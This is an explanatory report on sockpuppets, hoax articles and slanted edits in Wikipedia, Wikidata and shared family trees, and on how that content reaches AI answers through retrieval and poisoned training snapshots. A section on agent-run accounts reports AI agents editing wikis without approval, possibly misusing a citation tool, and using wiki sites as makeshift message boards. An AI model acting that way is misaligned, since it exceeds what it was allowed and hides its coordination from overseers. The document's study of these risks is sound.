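# Sockpuppets and fabricated entries in the crowd-edited databases that AI systems use

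## How crowd-edited databases work and how AI systems use them

A crowd-edited database is a reference source whose entries volunteers write and correct. Wikipedia is the best-known example. Others include Wikidata, which stores facts in a form that software can read, and the FamilySearch Family Tree, a single genealogy that its users build together. Almost anyone can edit these databases, usually without prior approval. The databases depend on this openness to stay large and current, but it also lets people insert invented or slanted material, sometimes through several accounts that appear to belong to unrelated people. AI systems look up facts in these databases and train on copies of them, so a false entry can reach people who have never opened the page it appears on.

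### Three kinds of database

A wiki is a website whose pages readers can edit in their browsers. Wikipedia has more than 65 million articles in over 300 languages, according to Wikimedia Enterprise (2026), the service through which the non-profit Wikimedia Foundation sells data access to large companies. Wikipedia articles are written in prose with footnotes. In the article on the physicist Marie Curie, for instance, readers learn that her father was a teacher, and the footnotes should lead them to books or articles where they can check such facts.

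A knowledge graph breaks the same information into separate statements, each made of an item, a property and a value. Wikidata is the largest open one. Wikimedia Enterprise gives the example "Marie Curie, occupation, physicist". Wikidata identifies items and properties by code numbers, so a program can follow links from item to item without parsing prose. For example, Q42 P31 Q5 means that the novelist Douglas Adams (Q42) is an instance of (P31) a human (Q5). A statement can carry a reference, but it has no surrounding paragraph whose tone might make a reader suspicious, so "Person A, father, person B" looks the same whether or not it is true.

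On a shared family tree, each entry is a profile of one person. Curie's would have her name, her birth in Warsaw in 1867, links to the profiles of her parents, her husband Pierre and her two daughters, and any records users have attached. FamilySearch users all edit the same profile of a dead person instead of keeping private copies, so one wrong link to a parent changes the recorded ancestry of all that person's descendants.

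In all three, an edit normally appears before anyone checks it. On most Wikipedia pages, it appears as soon as the editor saves it. The page's history keeps every earlier version, along with the account that made each change and the time. Volunteers look through recent changes, editors follow pages they care about, and bots undo the crudest damage. Anyone who spots a bad edit can revert it, which restores the earlier text. However, administrators can lock a page against some or all editors, and some language editions hold back newcomers' changes until an experienced editor approves them. Only administrators can delete a whole article, and they sometimes do so after a public discussion.

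Wikidata and the family trees also have edit histories and reverts, but often fewer people checking the changes. Wikidata had about 119 million entries and some 24,000 active volunteers a month in October 2025, or roughly 5,000 entries per volunteer, according to *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025), by Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that develops Wikidata's software. About a third of the entries are catalogue data for scholarly articles, according to The Signpost (2026), the Wikipedia editors' newspaper. Without those, there are still more than 3,000 entries per volunteer. On a family tree, only a handful of descendants may be likely to notice a change to an obscure profile.

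The edit history and references together make up a statement's provenance, meaning who added it, when, and from what source. The history records the account and time automatically, but it cannot show who was behind the account.

### Sockpuppets and legitimate second accounts

A sockpuppet is an account that its owner passes off as independent of another account they control. The person or group behind a set of sockpuppets is the operator. Sockpuppets can help an operator get their way because volunteers settle disputes by discussion, where three accounts in agreement look like three people. They also let the operator spread suspicious edits over several accounts, so that no single edit history shows the pattern, or return after administrators have blocked an earlier account.

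Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy generally limits each editor to one account, but it allows many exceptions. An editor may keep a second account for using public computers, running a bot or teaching a class. Someone who edits under a real name may use a pseudonym for a subject that would cause trouble at home or at work. An editor may also abandon an old account and make a clean start, as long as they are not blocked or banned and the new account stays away from the old disputes. Editors should normally link their accounts publicly, unless a link would defeat the purpose of having separate accounts. They may never use two accounts in one discussion as though they were two people.

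Wikipedians use the term "meatpuppets" for friends or colleagues recruited to act together. A 2005 decision by the Arbitration Committee, Wikipedia's panel for intractable disputes, allows editors to treat them as one user with sockpuppets when nobody can tell the difference. People can also edit without an account. Wikipedia used to display the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) of anyone who edited while logged out. According to Wikipedia's information page on temporary accounts, these editors now appear under an automatic temporary name, and only some editors can see the IP address behind it. The change protects privacy but gives ordinary volunteers less evidence when they suspect that two editors are the same person.

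One person can write a hoax article from a single account, without sockpuppets, and many sockpuppets never add a false fact.

### What can be wrong with an entry

A fabricated entry is an article, item or profile about something that does not exist or did not happen. One example would be a Wikipedia article on a minor nineteenth-century bridge engineer who never lived, which Wikipedians would call a hoax article. If the engineer did live, but someone falsely added that he was the secret son of a duke, the article would contain a false statement but would not be a fabricated entry. An editor who confirmed that the engineer existed would not have checked the claim about his father.

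Slanted content is harder to deal with because every sentence may be accurate. An article that lists the engineer's prizes but omits the bridge that collapsed would pass a fact-check. An editor can only spot the problem by knowing what is missing, and perhaps who wanted it left out.

A footnote may cite a book that does not exist, or a real book that does not mention the duke. It may also be a circular citation, which looks like independent support but leads back to the claim's own author or to the database itself. For example, a local history website copies the claim about the duke from Wikipedia, and a later editor, in good faith, cites the website as proof. The same loop can run between databases, as when a family tree cites Wikipedia and Wikidata cites the family tree.

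Most vandalism is meant to be seen, such as an insult that replaces a paragraph to make people laugh. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research which found that editors revert Wikipedia vandalism within a few minutes on average. It would be a mistake to apply that average to deliberate fabrications, because the people who write them want the text to look dull and correct.

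Text from AI writing tools can contain invented facts and references even when nobody meant to deceive. In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) estimated the tools' influence on Wikipedia by tracking words they favour, such as "crucial" and "additionally". They compared article versions up to 2025 with the trend from before the tools spread, and put the influence at about 1% in some subject categories, though the results varied with the words they chose. This figure is not an error rate, because text in an AI-influenced style can still be accurate. An honest editor's AI-written paragraph with a non-existent reference can look exactly like a hoaxer's work, and often only the account's other edits help tell them apart.

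### Retrieval and training

A language model is a program that generates text after processing a very large body of writing. Material from a crowd-edited database can get into its answers in two ways.

In retrieval, an AI system looks up documents or statements when a user asks a question and gives them to the model to answer from. It may search the web, request a Wikipedia article, or query Wikidata. In training, which happens earlier, developers run text through the model and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts that text well. Some of that text comes from snapshots, which are dated copies of a whole database that anyone can download. Researchers use the term poisoning for altering the data used in either process to change the model's output in a desired way.

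Suppose a sockpuppet edits the engineer's article on a Monday in March to name the duke as the engineer's father. On Wednesday, a user asks a chatbot about the engineer. The chatbot's software searches the web, fetches the article and passes the text to the model. The answer repeats the false claim and links to Wikipedia. In June, a descendant notices the edit and reverts it. From then on, a system that reads the live page gets the corrected text.

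Meanwhile the sentence has also gone into the April snapshot, which would not have included it if the descendant had acted on the Monday afternoon. A developer downloads that snapshot, trains a model on it over the summer and releases the model in the autumn. By then the article has been correct for months, but the revert did not change the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues stress that malicious text stays in a snapshot even if moderators remove it from the site soon afterwards. The model may now mention the duke without looking anything up or giving a link. Or it may not have learned about him, since one sentence is a tiny part of its training data. If it did, the lasting remedy is a later model trained on cleaner data, although looking up the corrected article may override the error in the meantime.

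Retrieval picks up both changes and corrections fairly soon, while a trained model keeps what was in its training snapshot. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published new pages on public websites and monitored ten AI search services. Among the services that cited the pages, the delay ranged from 24 hours to more than five days. Those were ordinary web posts, and a Wikipedia article may appear sooner because search engines index the site closely. Corrections can also lag, because search engines work partly from stored copies.

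Some retrieval systems also run on snapshots. A version of the Wikidata Embedding Project's search index built from a May 2026 snapshot went live on 17 July, according to *Add Wikidata Vector Database to WMF infrastructure for easy access*, a 2026 ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, the developers' task tracker. A correction made to Wikidata in early June would have been missing from the index at launch. Users would still get the correction if their application used the index only to find the right item and then fetched its current statements.

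Chatbots differ a good deal in how often they search the web rather than rely on training data. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) put the same 1,000 prompts to four models released between February and May 2026. GPT-5.3-chat ran a web search for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. In conversations that 613 users of the four companies' chatbots donated to the study, the share of answers involving a search has risen over time. This trend should make corrections matter more, but one chatbot could still answer a question about the engineer from this morning's article while another answers the same question from last year's snapshot.

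### How much AI systems draw on Wikipedia and Wikidata

Published figures for Wikipedia's share of AI citations range from under 1% to nearly 50%, mostly because they use different denominators.

The communications firm 5W estimated in a press release, *ChatGPT's New Gatekeepers* (2026), that Wikipedia has 47.9% of ChatGPT's "top-10 source share". That is its share of the citations going to the ten most-cited sources, and it leaves out the thousands of other sources ChatGPT cites. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) counted all the links that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in response to 712 questions on politics, health and the environment. Wikipedia was the most-cited site, and its share works out at about 3.6% of citations.

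The lowest figure comes from Limy, a company that tracks AI citations for its customers, which found that Wikipedia made up 0.39% of 7.6 billion citations. Its customers presumably care more about products than about history or science, which would lower Wikipedia's share. Limy also recorded a fall in that share from 1.46% to 0.22% over twelve months, mostly in one abrupt drop between March and April 2026 and mostly at OpenAI. Such a sudden drop looks more like a change in one company's search system, or in Limy's sample, than a change in what people ask. Any of these percentages could be out of date within a month.

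In a Pew Research Center study of Google searches from March 2025, Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit were the most common sources in both AI summaries and standard results. Together they supplied 15% of the sources in the summaries and 17% of those in the standard results, according to Search Engine Journal. Wikipedia was somewhat more common in the summaries.

The audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos seems the best guide for general questions, because it sampled public-interest queries and makes clear what total its percentages are based on. But counting links understates how much AI systems use their sources. Amani and colleagues found that between 14% and 53% of the claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok matched pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite. They also found links that had not come from any search and so presumably came from training. In ChatGPT's answers,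 these links pointed overwhelmingly to Wikipedia.

Averages are also a poor guide to the subjects on which hoaxes appear. A fabricated entry about an invented engineer and its copies may be the only pages about him, whereas thousands of pages besides Wikipedia cover a famous politician. Some of those copies could be AI-written. Allaham and Diakopoulos used a detector on the cited pages they could read and classed about 16% as likely AI-written, though they did not trace where those pages got their facts.

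The available numbers for Wikidata mostly measure what AI systems can access, rather than what they use. In October 2025 Wikimedia Deutschland opened the Wikidata Embedding Project, which converts items into vectors, lists of numbers that place items with similar meanings close together. An AI system can then search Wikidata by meaning, without the exact name or code. The index covers the about 23 million items that have at least one Wikipedia article, out of a total that Wikimedia Enterprise now puts at over 120 million. Saadé (2025), who manages the project, has also presented a server that lets language models search for items, follow their relationships and run database queries. A false statement in Wikidata therefore has a more direct path into AI answers than it had two years ago, at least if it is in an indexed item.

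Companies also pay for direct feeds. In January 2026 Wikimedia Enterprise named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners alongside Google. Its products closely match the two routes. One returns the latest version of an article on request, one streams changes as they happen, and one provides hourly snapshots of the whole database.

Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the training words for BERT, a Google language model from 2018, and was one of five datasets used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Those proportions are out of date, and Wikipedia's share of current training data is much harder to determine. Wikimedia Enterprise still calls Wikipedia one of the highest-quality datasets for training language models. The claim is plausible, but Wikimedia Enterprise sells access to that data.

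### Precision, recall and kinds of evidence

Tests of methods for catching bad content or false accounts commonly report precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly bad, and recall is the share of bad cases that the method flags. If 20 of 1,000 new edits are fabrications, and a filter flags 30 edits, including 15 of the fabrications, its precision is 50% (15 of 30) and its recall is 75% (15 of 20). Where fabrications are ten times rarer, the same filter's recall may hold up while its precision falls sharply, because honest edits still set off about as many false alarms. Recall is also hard to measure in this field because researchers must know about all the bad cases, including those nobody has found.

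That difficulty affects the other evidence too. Case reports can establish that a hoax happened, how long it lasted and how it was discovered, but they cover only exposed hoaxes and cannot show how common hoaxes are. Studies of many hoaxes can show what the exposed ones have in common, but the best-made hoaxes may still be online and missing from the data. Tests of detectors measure precision and recall on examples that researchers have already labelled, which may be easier than what editors usually encounter. Someone who questions a public chatbot sees what real users would have seen on that date, but usually cannot tell whether the answer came from retrieval or training, and the company may change the system the next week. Laboratory experiments can establish cause and effect because researchers control the data and can run the model with and without the false statement. However, they often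 start with that statement already in place, so they don't test whether volunteer editors would have removed it.

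## Case reports from Wikipedia

Much of what the public knows about sockpuppets on Wikipedia comes from cases that editors or journalists exposed and wrote up in detail. In some, a person made up places, wars or gods. In others, someone with a client or a cause used several accounts to slant articles about real people and companies, mostly by adding true sentences.

### Invented articles

A Chinese woman who edited as Zhemao created one of the largest hoaxes in Wikipedia's history. From 2012 to 2022 she wrote more than 200 linked articles on Russian history, mainly medieval, for the Chinese-language Wikipedia. They ran to millions of words, according to Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed*. The best known described a great silver mine at Kashin, supposedly opened by the principality of Tver. Zhemao invented the mine, though Kashin is a real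 town and Tver was a real medieval state. According to an extract from Vice magazine in Slashdot's *A Bored Chinese Housewife Spent Years Falsifying Russian History On Wikipedia*, the article claimed that peasants discovered the silver in 1344 and that more than 40,000 slaves and freedmen worked there. Zhemao also described the local soil and the refining process.

She could not read Russian or English, so she put foreign sources through translation software and used her imagination where the output left gaps. She started in 2010 by embellishing the life of Heshen, a Qing dynasty official, and moved on to Russia two years later with the biography of Tsar Alexander I. After that, by her own account, she wrote new articles to fill the holes in the earlier ones. In her articles, Moscow and Tver fought a long war over who should own the mine. The novelist who exposed her noted, in a post quoted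 in IFLScience's *Woman Writes Fake Russian History on Wikipedia for Over a Decade*, that she also inserted invented characters into articles about real historical figures. A reader who doubted the mine and followed a link could therefore land on another article she had written that treated the mine as real, and mistake it for corroboration.

Her footnotes pointed to obscure foreign works. She cited a nonexistent Chinese translation of Sergey Solovyov's 29-volume *History of Russia from the Earliest Times*. Other references gave nonexistent page numbers or editions, and a footnote on medieval mining led to an article about modern automated mines. Editors of the Chinese Wikipedia checked articles for proper sources and for plagiarism, but they assumed in good faith that the sources matched the text.

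Zhemao also gave people reasons to trust her. On her profile, she claimed to be a diplomat's daughter with a doctorate in world history from Moscow State University and a Russian husband, and she posted a petition in the husband's name about the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. She ran at least four sockpuppets. One posed as a doctoral student at Peking University who specialised in Russian history and knew Zhemao personally. She held a public conversation with another. A further account had edits going back to 2010, but she took control of it only in 2019, so editors could not judge its current user by its age. In early 2022 a veteran editor gave her a barnstar, an award Wikipedians give for good work. Reviewers had also granted "featured article" status, the site's top quality grade, to her article on a real subject, the Soviet deportation of Chinese people. Versions of it appeared on the English,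 Arabic and Russian Wikipedias.

Yifan, a fantasy novelist, caught Zhemao while looking for ideas for a book. He liked the mine, but noticed that the Russian Wikipedia, which should have had the fullest account, had much shorter articles on the same subjects or none at all. He asked Russian speakers to check the references and posted the results on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, in June 2022. Zhemao apologised the same month. She was a housewife without an advanced degree, and she said she had created the sockpuppets out of loneliness. Boing Boing's *Chinese woman spent a decade building Borgesian fake Russian history on Wikipedia* (2022) quotes her regret that "a circle of academic friends collapsed".

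Administrators blocked the accounts and deleted most of the articles within weeks. Volunteers needed longer to correct her edits to real subjects, because they had to separate true sentences from false ones across more than 300 articles, sometimes with help from specialists. They had not finished a month later. An ordinary editor who could find a Russian speaker to ask could have made any of the checks that exposed her, but apparently nobody had thought to do so for ten years.

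A hoax can last just as long with almost no effort. On 29 May 2005 someone without an account, using an Australian IP address, created an article about Jar'Edo Wens, an invented Aboriginal god of "earthly knowledge and physical might". The name is probably "Jared Owens" with the spaces and capitals moved. The article had two sentences and no sources. Its author was active for eleven minutes and left no persona or supporting accounts to defend it. In August 2009 an editor tagged the page for several problems, including the lack of sources, but nobody flagged it as a possible hoax until November 2014. An administrator deleted it in March 2015, after nine years and nine months. At the time it was the longest-lived hoax Wikipedians had found, and most known hoaxes last for a much shorter time.

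By then the article had versions in French, Polish, Russian and Turkish, and an entry in Wikidata. A 2012 book on atheism had also included the god in a list of 500 gods and religions that have fallen out of favour. The article could then have cited that book as a source, which would have made the citation circular.

Language models can produce, with little effort, the kind of detail on which Zhemao spent ten years. Maiberg (2024), in *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*, a report for the technology site 404 Media, described an article of more than 2,000 words about Amberlisihar, an Ottoman fortress supposedly built at Trabzon in 1466. It had sections on the name, the construction, several sieges and the restoration after Russian shelling in the First World War. The fortress never existed, although the sultan in the story, Mehmed the Conqueror, was real. The citations were correctly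 formatted but referred to books and papers that do not exist. A careful reader might have been suspicious of a sentence, quoted by Maiberg, saying that the duration of construction "is not specified", followed by one saying that the work probably took several years. Chatbots often fill space in this way, while a historian with nothing to report would normally have left the point out.

The editors who told Maiberg about the fortress belong to WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group that looks for machine-written text. They find the crudest examples by searching for stock phrases. In November 2023, the article on the Chester Mental Health Center in Illinois contained the words "As of my last knowledge update in January 2022". Ilyas Lebleu, one of the group's founders, considered invented citations more serious because they can go unnoticed for months.

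Lebleu called the fortress a hoax, but AI tools have also added unsupported text to translated articles, apparently without any intent to deceive. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that Wikipedia editors restricted some contributors whom an outside body had paid to translate articles with AI. Some of the translations had different sources from the originals or new sentences with no source, and others had whole paragraphs sourced from unrelated material. Zhemao also began with machine translation and ended up with text that her sources did not support, but she knew which parts she had made up and could identify them for the people who had to clean up the articles.

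### Networks with a client or a cause

Wiki-PR was a consulting firm in Austin, Texas, that offered to edit clients' articles through a "network of established Wikipedia editors and admins". Its marketing claimed more than 12,000 clients. Volunteers began to investigate a large group of linked accounts in 2012, and by October 2013 administrators had blocked more than 250 of them. The clients were real and included the travel company Priceline, but the accounts concealed that the firm was writing the articles. They also cited articles that the firm had planted on websites where almost anyone can publish, so the evidence of a client's importance came from the client's own agent. The same few websites kept turning up in unrelated articles, which helped investigators expose the firm and find other articles it had worked on. Several customers then confirmed its role to journalists.

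Wiki-PR's chief executive replied that the firm's editors were not sockpuppets because they were real people, hundreds of whom it paid. That distinction makes little difference on Wikipedia, which treats "meatpuppets", people recruited to edit on someone else's behalf, much like sockpuppets. In June 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation changed its terms of use to require paid editors to disclose the connection. Former employees have since said that a second firm, started by Wiki-PR's founders, went on editing clients' articles anyway.

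Administrators of the English Wikipedia blocked the next large network, a group of 381 accounts, at the end of August 2015 after a two-month investigation. They named it Orangemoody after the first account they had found. The operators looked for businesses and individuals whose draft articles reviewers had rejected, often because the drafts read like advertisements. Some of the accounts then posed as Wikipedia administrators and demanded payment to publish the article and protect it from deletion. The operators may have been involved in some of the original deletions. Editors removed more than 200 promotional articles. Most of the targets were medium-sized companies, but they also included a Cuban musician.

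Both networks worked for many clients on one language edition, whereas an operation on behalf of David Woodard, a little-known American composer and artist, placed articles about him in almost every language edition of Wikipedia. *The article in the most languages* (Grnrchst, 2025), an investigation for The Signpost, found that by late 2024 there were articles about Woodard in more languages than about any country or Wikipedia itself. The number eventually reached 335. Grnrchst reviewed them all and judged that existing editors had written six independently. The rest came from one busy account called Swmmng, from logged-out editors on proxy connections around the world, and from accounts that existed mainly to create one article each. As many as 200 accounts took part over more than a decade.

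Swmmng wrote in at least 92 languages between August 2017 and March 2019, creating about one new article every six days. Most of the articles were very short, and Grnrchst thought Swmmng was probably pasting in machine translations. After another user asked Swmmng about the articles on 11 March 2019, new ones almost stopped appearing. When they resumed in earnest, the operator was more careful. From December 2021 to June 2025, 183 accounts each created one article on a different Wikipedia. Each account also made some trivial edits to other pages before and after, so it would have looked like a normal newcomer on its own, but the 183 edit histories were almost identical.

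Woodard is a real person, and most of the operation promoted him. Its accounts and proxies added his name to at least 93 articles on the English Wikipedia alone, including those on pliers, the brown pelican and a German motorway, often citing his self-published writing. The worst alteration Grnrchst described was the omission of two words from a headline. Woodard had led an expedition to Nueva Germania, a settlement in Paraguay founded by German white supremacists, and a San Francisco news site had used the words "Pure Aryan" in its headline about the trip. The English article cited the headline without those words. When another editor complained on the discussion page, Swmmng tried to remove the complaint. Every translation repeated the shortened headline, so anyone reading the footnotes would have got a milder idea of what the press had written.

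A few communities resisted before anyone saw the whole pattern. Editors of the Italian Wikipedia noticed something odd about how their article had been created, deleted it, and kept it deleted when another account tried to restore it. Polish editors removed an article from public view because it was gibberish, but a different account replaced it within a week. Neither community could easily have known that hundreds of others had the same problem. The sheer number of language links finally drew attention to it.

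Grnrchst concluded that Woodard or someone close to him was behind the network, based on its interests, its apparent base in Prague and its access to personal photographs. A later sockpuppet investigation confirmed only that the accounts were connected. Stewards, the volunteers with powers across all Wikipedias, deleted 235 of the articles, and local communities discussed the rest one by one. Only 20 articles were left a month after the full report.

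Those deletions don't affect the snapshots that developers downloaded between 2017 and 2025. Some of the affected editions are so small that a machine-translated page may be a noticeable part of the text available in that language. A model trained on it would learn bad grammar along with the publicity. The material also spread through Wikidata. In April 2020, one of the accounts added a new photograph of Woodard to his Wikidata entry, and it then appeared in every Wikipedia article about him that takes its summary box from Wikidata.

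Portland Communications, a London public relations firm, hired a middleman to edit Wikipedia after getting into trouble over earlier edits, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026). The Bureau found evidence of edits made for Portland's clients, including the state of Qatar, between 2016 and 2024. Many of the edits up to 2021 came from a business called Web3 Consulting, according to Briefly's *Prominent PR firm accused of commissioning favourable changes to Wikipedia pages*. Some edits obscured mentions of a major terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen. Neither Portland nor Qatar answered the Bureau's questions, and Portland has denied having a relationship with Web3 Consulting.

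In this case the Bureau's journalists started with people inside the industry, because the edit histories could not show who was paying. They spent months winning the confidence of public relations staff who had signed non-disclosure agreements. The Bureau also reported that professionals prefer small, gradual changes because these tend to last longer. Alberto Fittarelli, who studies influence operations at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, said in the lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026) that such edits seem credible "precisely because they are hardly noticeable".

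During the 2026 US midterm campaign, a group of accounts used the same approach, but more hurriedly. On 21 September, an account called 4hgoat rewrote the "Political positions" section of the article on Amish Shah, the Democratic candidate in Arizona's 1st congressional district. Mantzarlis (2026) compared the versions in *Sockpuppets rewrote Wikipedia to present Democratic candidates as socialists*. The account replaced a description of Shah as a "moderate Democrat" with a reputation for working with both parties. The new text mentioned his appearance at a 2019 health care panel organised by the Democratic Socialists of America and his past support for Medicare for All, a proposal for government health insurance. A week later, the account added that Shah "has been described by his opponents as a socialist".

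That last sentence was true, since his opponent had said so in a speech on 10 September. Mantzarlis does not dispute that the panel took place, and the Republican Party was circulating video of it. The rewrite was slanted because it replaced the usual description with the other side's attack. An administrator restored the earlier wording on 8 October, two and a half weeks after the first rewrite. The page had about 10,800 views in that time.

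Administrators blocked 4hgoat and 12 other accounts. Technical records showed that some shared devices and locations, and others had tried to restore the same text within minutes or hours of an earlier account's block. Nine accounts had made 163 edits to pages about competitive races in the ten weeks before the election, most of them aimed at candidates in five Republican-held districts that Democrats hoped to win. A shared device links accounts to each other but does not establish whether its user was a party worker, a contractor or an unaffiliated enthusiast.

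The 4hgoat accounts were clumsier than Portland's alleged middleman, and editors caught them within weeks rather than years. That may still have been too late for the election, because a correction on 8 October did not help people who had read Shah's page in September and already made up their minds.

### Accounts run by AI agents

In all these networks, a person presumably decided what each account would write, even when software did the translating. For some of the accounts that have appeared in 2026, an AI agent may have decided instead. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as opening web pages and filling in forms, so it can also edit Wikipedia.

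On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had found edits to its wikis by agents it believed OpenAI operated. The longest quotations from its statement are in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). Almost all the edits were tests in "sandbox" areas, where people can practice editing, and none was on a page visible to general readers. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, and the Foundation suspected an attempt to misuse it. Wikipedia allows bots if their owners disclose them and get approval from the community, but nobody had asked for approval in these cases.

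In *Wikimedia Foundation*, a report for the news site The Record, Greig (2026) described the edits as unpublished. The Foundation said more narrowly that the agents had saved edits to its wikis, but in places where ordinary readers do not go. It found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or data, or that the agents had used its sites to coordinate with one another.

The Wikimedia Foundation investigated because of reports about other websites. Satter reported for Reuters that OpenAI had confirmed a month earlier that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's request for comment on the Wikimedia edits, and their attribution to its agents rests on the Foundation's investigation. The Foundation has published a list of the edits, so outsiders can at least examine what the agents wrote.

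The Foundation's findings include no fabricated entries, and "sockpuppet" fits poorly because nobody has shown that the accounts were pretending to be separate people. The Foundation worried about what might come next, including "misleading edits at scale" that volunteers would have to find and undo. It also complained about how much work it took to trace this activity to a company. A volunteer looking at one odd edit, without the Foundation's security staff, has little chance of tracing it.

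In an earlier and more public incident, Wikipedia's editors banned an account that an AI agent was running without approval, and the agent then complained about its treatment in a blogger's style. The agent was less autonomous than it first appeared. Its owner called the ban an overreaction but conceded that he "might have suggested" the agent write about the experience, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook*. An account that behaves like a machine may still have a person with a motive behind it, and blocking the account does not stop that person from starting another.

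### How the edits got past volunteers

Operators in these cases repeatedly exploit topics that few people read, trust that others have earned, apparent agreement between accounts or pages that come from a single source, and references that readers can't check.

The person who invented Jar'Edo Wens accidentally provided a small test of whether obscurity helps a hoax last. In the same eleven minutes, that person added a second god, "Yohrmum", to a list in the English Wikipedia's main article on Aboriginal religion, and editors removed it much sooner. "Yohrmum" is also the more obvious joke, so the comparison isn't a clean one, but it makes sense that a busy page would have more people watching it. The Kashin mine and the Woodard articles in small languages had few readers who knew the subject. Shah's page was not obscure, with some 600 views a day, but there the slant seems to have helped the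 edits last, because thousands of people can read that a candidate attended a panel and have no reason to object.

The deceptive editors gained trust in several ways. Zhemao invented a doctorate and took over an account with a long history. Orangemoody's accounts impersonated administrators, and the later Woodard accounts built up a short record of harmless edits. These tactics work because volunteers have to judge strangers quickly and mostly want to be welcoming. After the Woodard network came to light, a member of the Wikipedia in Tumbuka, a language of southern Africa, told Grnrchst about the "hope and joy" of thinking that the small community had gained another native editor, when the account was actually a promotional sockpuppet. Communities could respond by treating newcomers with more suspicion, but this would mostly hurt genuine newcomers, and driving them away would do the most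 damage to the editions that need them most.

False agreement came from the articles themselves as well as from sockpuppets in discussions. The agreement between Zhemao's articles probably helped her more than her extra accounts did, because readers saw the articles, while the discussions were mainly for editors. In Woodard's case, the articles agreed across languages. Yifan had caught Zhemao by comparing the Chinese and Russian Wikipedias, but the same comparison would have failed for Woodard because the network had written nearly every version. An AI system that retrieves five pages and treats their agreement as support faces the same problem. Unless it can tell that the pages have a common author, it will be most confident about the claims an operator has repeated on the most pages.

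References can fail in at least three ways, and no single check catches them all. The works cited in the fortress article did not exist, which a library catalogue search would have shown. Lebleu also told Maiberg about an article on an obscure beetle that cited a real French journal paper, but the paper was about a species of crab and did not mention the beetle. Someone had to read it, in French, to find the problem. The articles Wiki-PR planted existed and supported the text that cited them, so an editor had to find out who had written them. A program that only confirms that a reference exists would catch the first kind of failure and might lend the other two undeserved credibility.

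Editors can often slant an article without this help with sources. Wikipedia's requirement for references does little to stop an editor who removes a well-sourced paragraph or replaces one accurate fact with another.

### Cases that never came to light

Many of the exposed operators were caught because they did too much. Woodard's network might still be running if it had stopped at forty languages, and Yifan might have passed over a shorter article about the mine. Wiki-PR used the same few websites too often, and the 4hgoat accounts kept restoring text that administrators had just removed. The alleged Portland edits were individually unremarkable and continued for up to eight years before insiders revealed them. These case reports don't show that operators are usually careless, because one who makes a few small edits a year and has discreet employees would not appear in them.

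The reports also contain little about what happened to the false or slanted text after it left Wikipedia. Grnrchst counted languages and accounts, and the people who cleaned up after Zhemao counted articles. None of them reported asking chatbots about the subject before and after the correction. For Zhemao this would hardly have been possible, since administrators deleted her articles months before ChatGPT's release. An invented card-game championship is one of the few cases in which somebody did check chatbots' answers. Mantzarlis came closer than most with his figure of 10,800 views, but it counts only human visitors, so it would not have risen if a chatbot had fetched Shah's page in late September and repeated the new wording to a thousand voters.

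## Case reports from knowledge graphs and shared family trees

Adding a false fact to Wikidata or a family tree only requires filling in a few fields, whereas Zhemao wrote millions of words to make her silver mine believable. Such cases are less well documented than those on Wikipedia. The public sources are mostly forum threads, volunteers' help pages and short news reports, and none of them establishes that one operator was behind several accounts.

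### Why structure changes the problem

A statement in a knowledge graph is too short to contain the kind of padding that might have exposed the fabricated article on the fortress of Amberlisihar. Ford and Iliadis (2023), in *Wikidata as Semantic Infrastructure*, point out that facts also lose their references when other services take them from Wikidata. The licence allows companies to reuse the data without naming the source, so someone who hears a false fact from a voice assistant may not know where to correct it.

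Identifiers make the statement easy to copy. A Wikidata item often lists a person's code numbers in library catalogues, family trees and other databases, so a program can match the records without comparing names. Wikipedia's summary boxes can also use text from Wikidata, and photographs such as Woodard's. Ford and Iliadis describe how this affected the English Wikipedia's article on *Night*, Elie Wiesel's book about his time in Nazi concentration camps. An editor had deliberately left the genre blank, because scholars disagree about it and Holocaust deniers call the book a novel. A bot copied "autobiographical novel" from the Italian Wikipedia into Wikidata, and the words appeared in the English article. The editor struggled to find out when the words had first appeared, because they also showed up in old versions of the page. Nobody was trying to deceive anyone, but a deliberate falsehood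 could have spread the same way.

Software can also combine a false statement with true ones to produce new false claims. If the duke falsely listed as the bridge engineer's father had a daughter, a search for her brothers will return the engineer. If the duke's father was a general, the engineer will appear as the general's grandson. Nobody entered either claim, so neither has an edit history, and an editor who notices one has to trace it back to the statement that produced it.

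### One profile for each ancestor

A family tree depends heavily on this kind of inference. Users enter a person's parents, spouses and children, and the software works out the more distant relationships.

WikiTree and Geni, like FamilySearch, aim to have a single profile for every person. Two cousins who start separately will eventually both create a profile of the same great-grandmother, and someone then merges the two. *It Runs in the Family* (2019), a paper on finding alternative spellings of names, explains that genealogy sites encourage such merges when they detect similar profiles. The merge joins the trees, and each cousin gains the ancestors that the other entered. This is the main attraction of a shared tree, but it also means a family can acquire an invented branch that none of its members entered.

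The three sites differ in who can stop an edit. On FamilySearch, any user can change nearly all profiles of dead people. On WikiTree, each profile has a manager, and the site's volunteer projects can protect profiles that attract false connections. Geni has volunteer curators who can lock profiles, and the site can disconnect a whole tree from its main tree.

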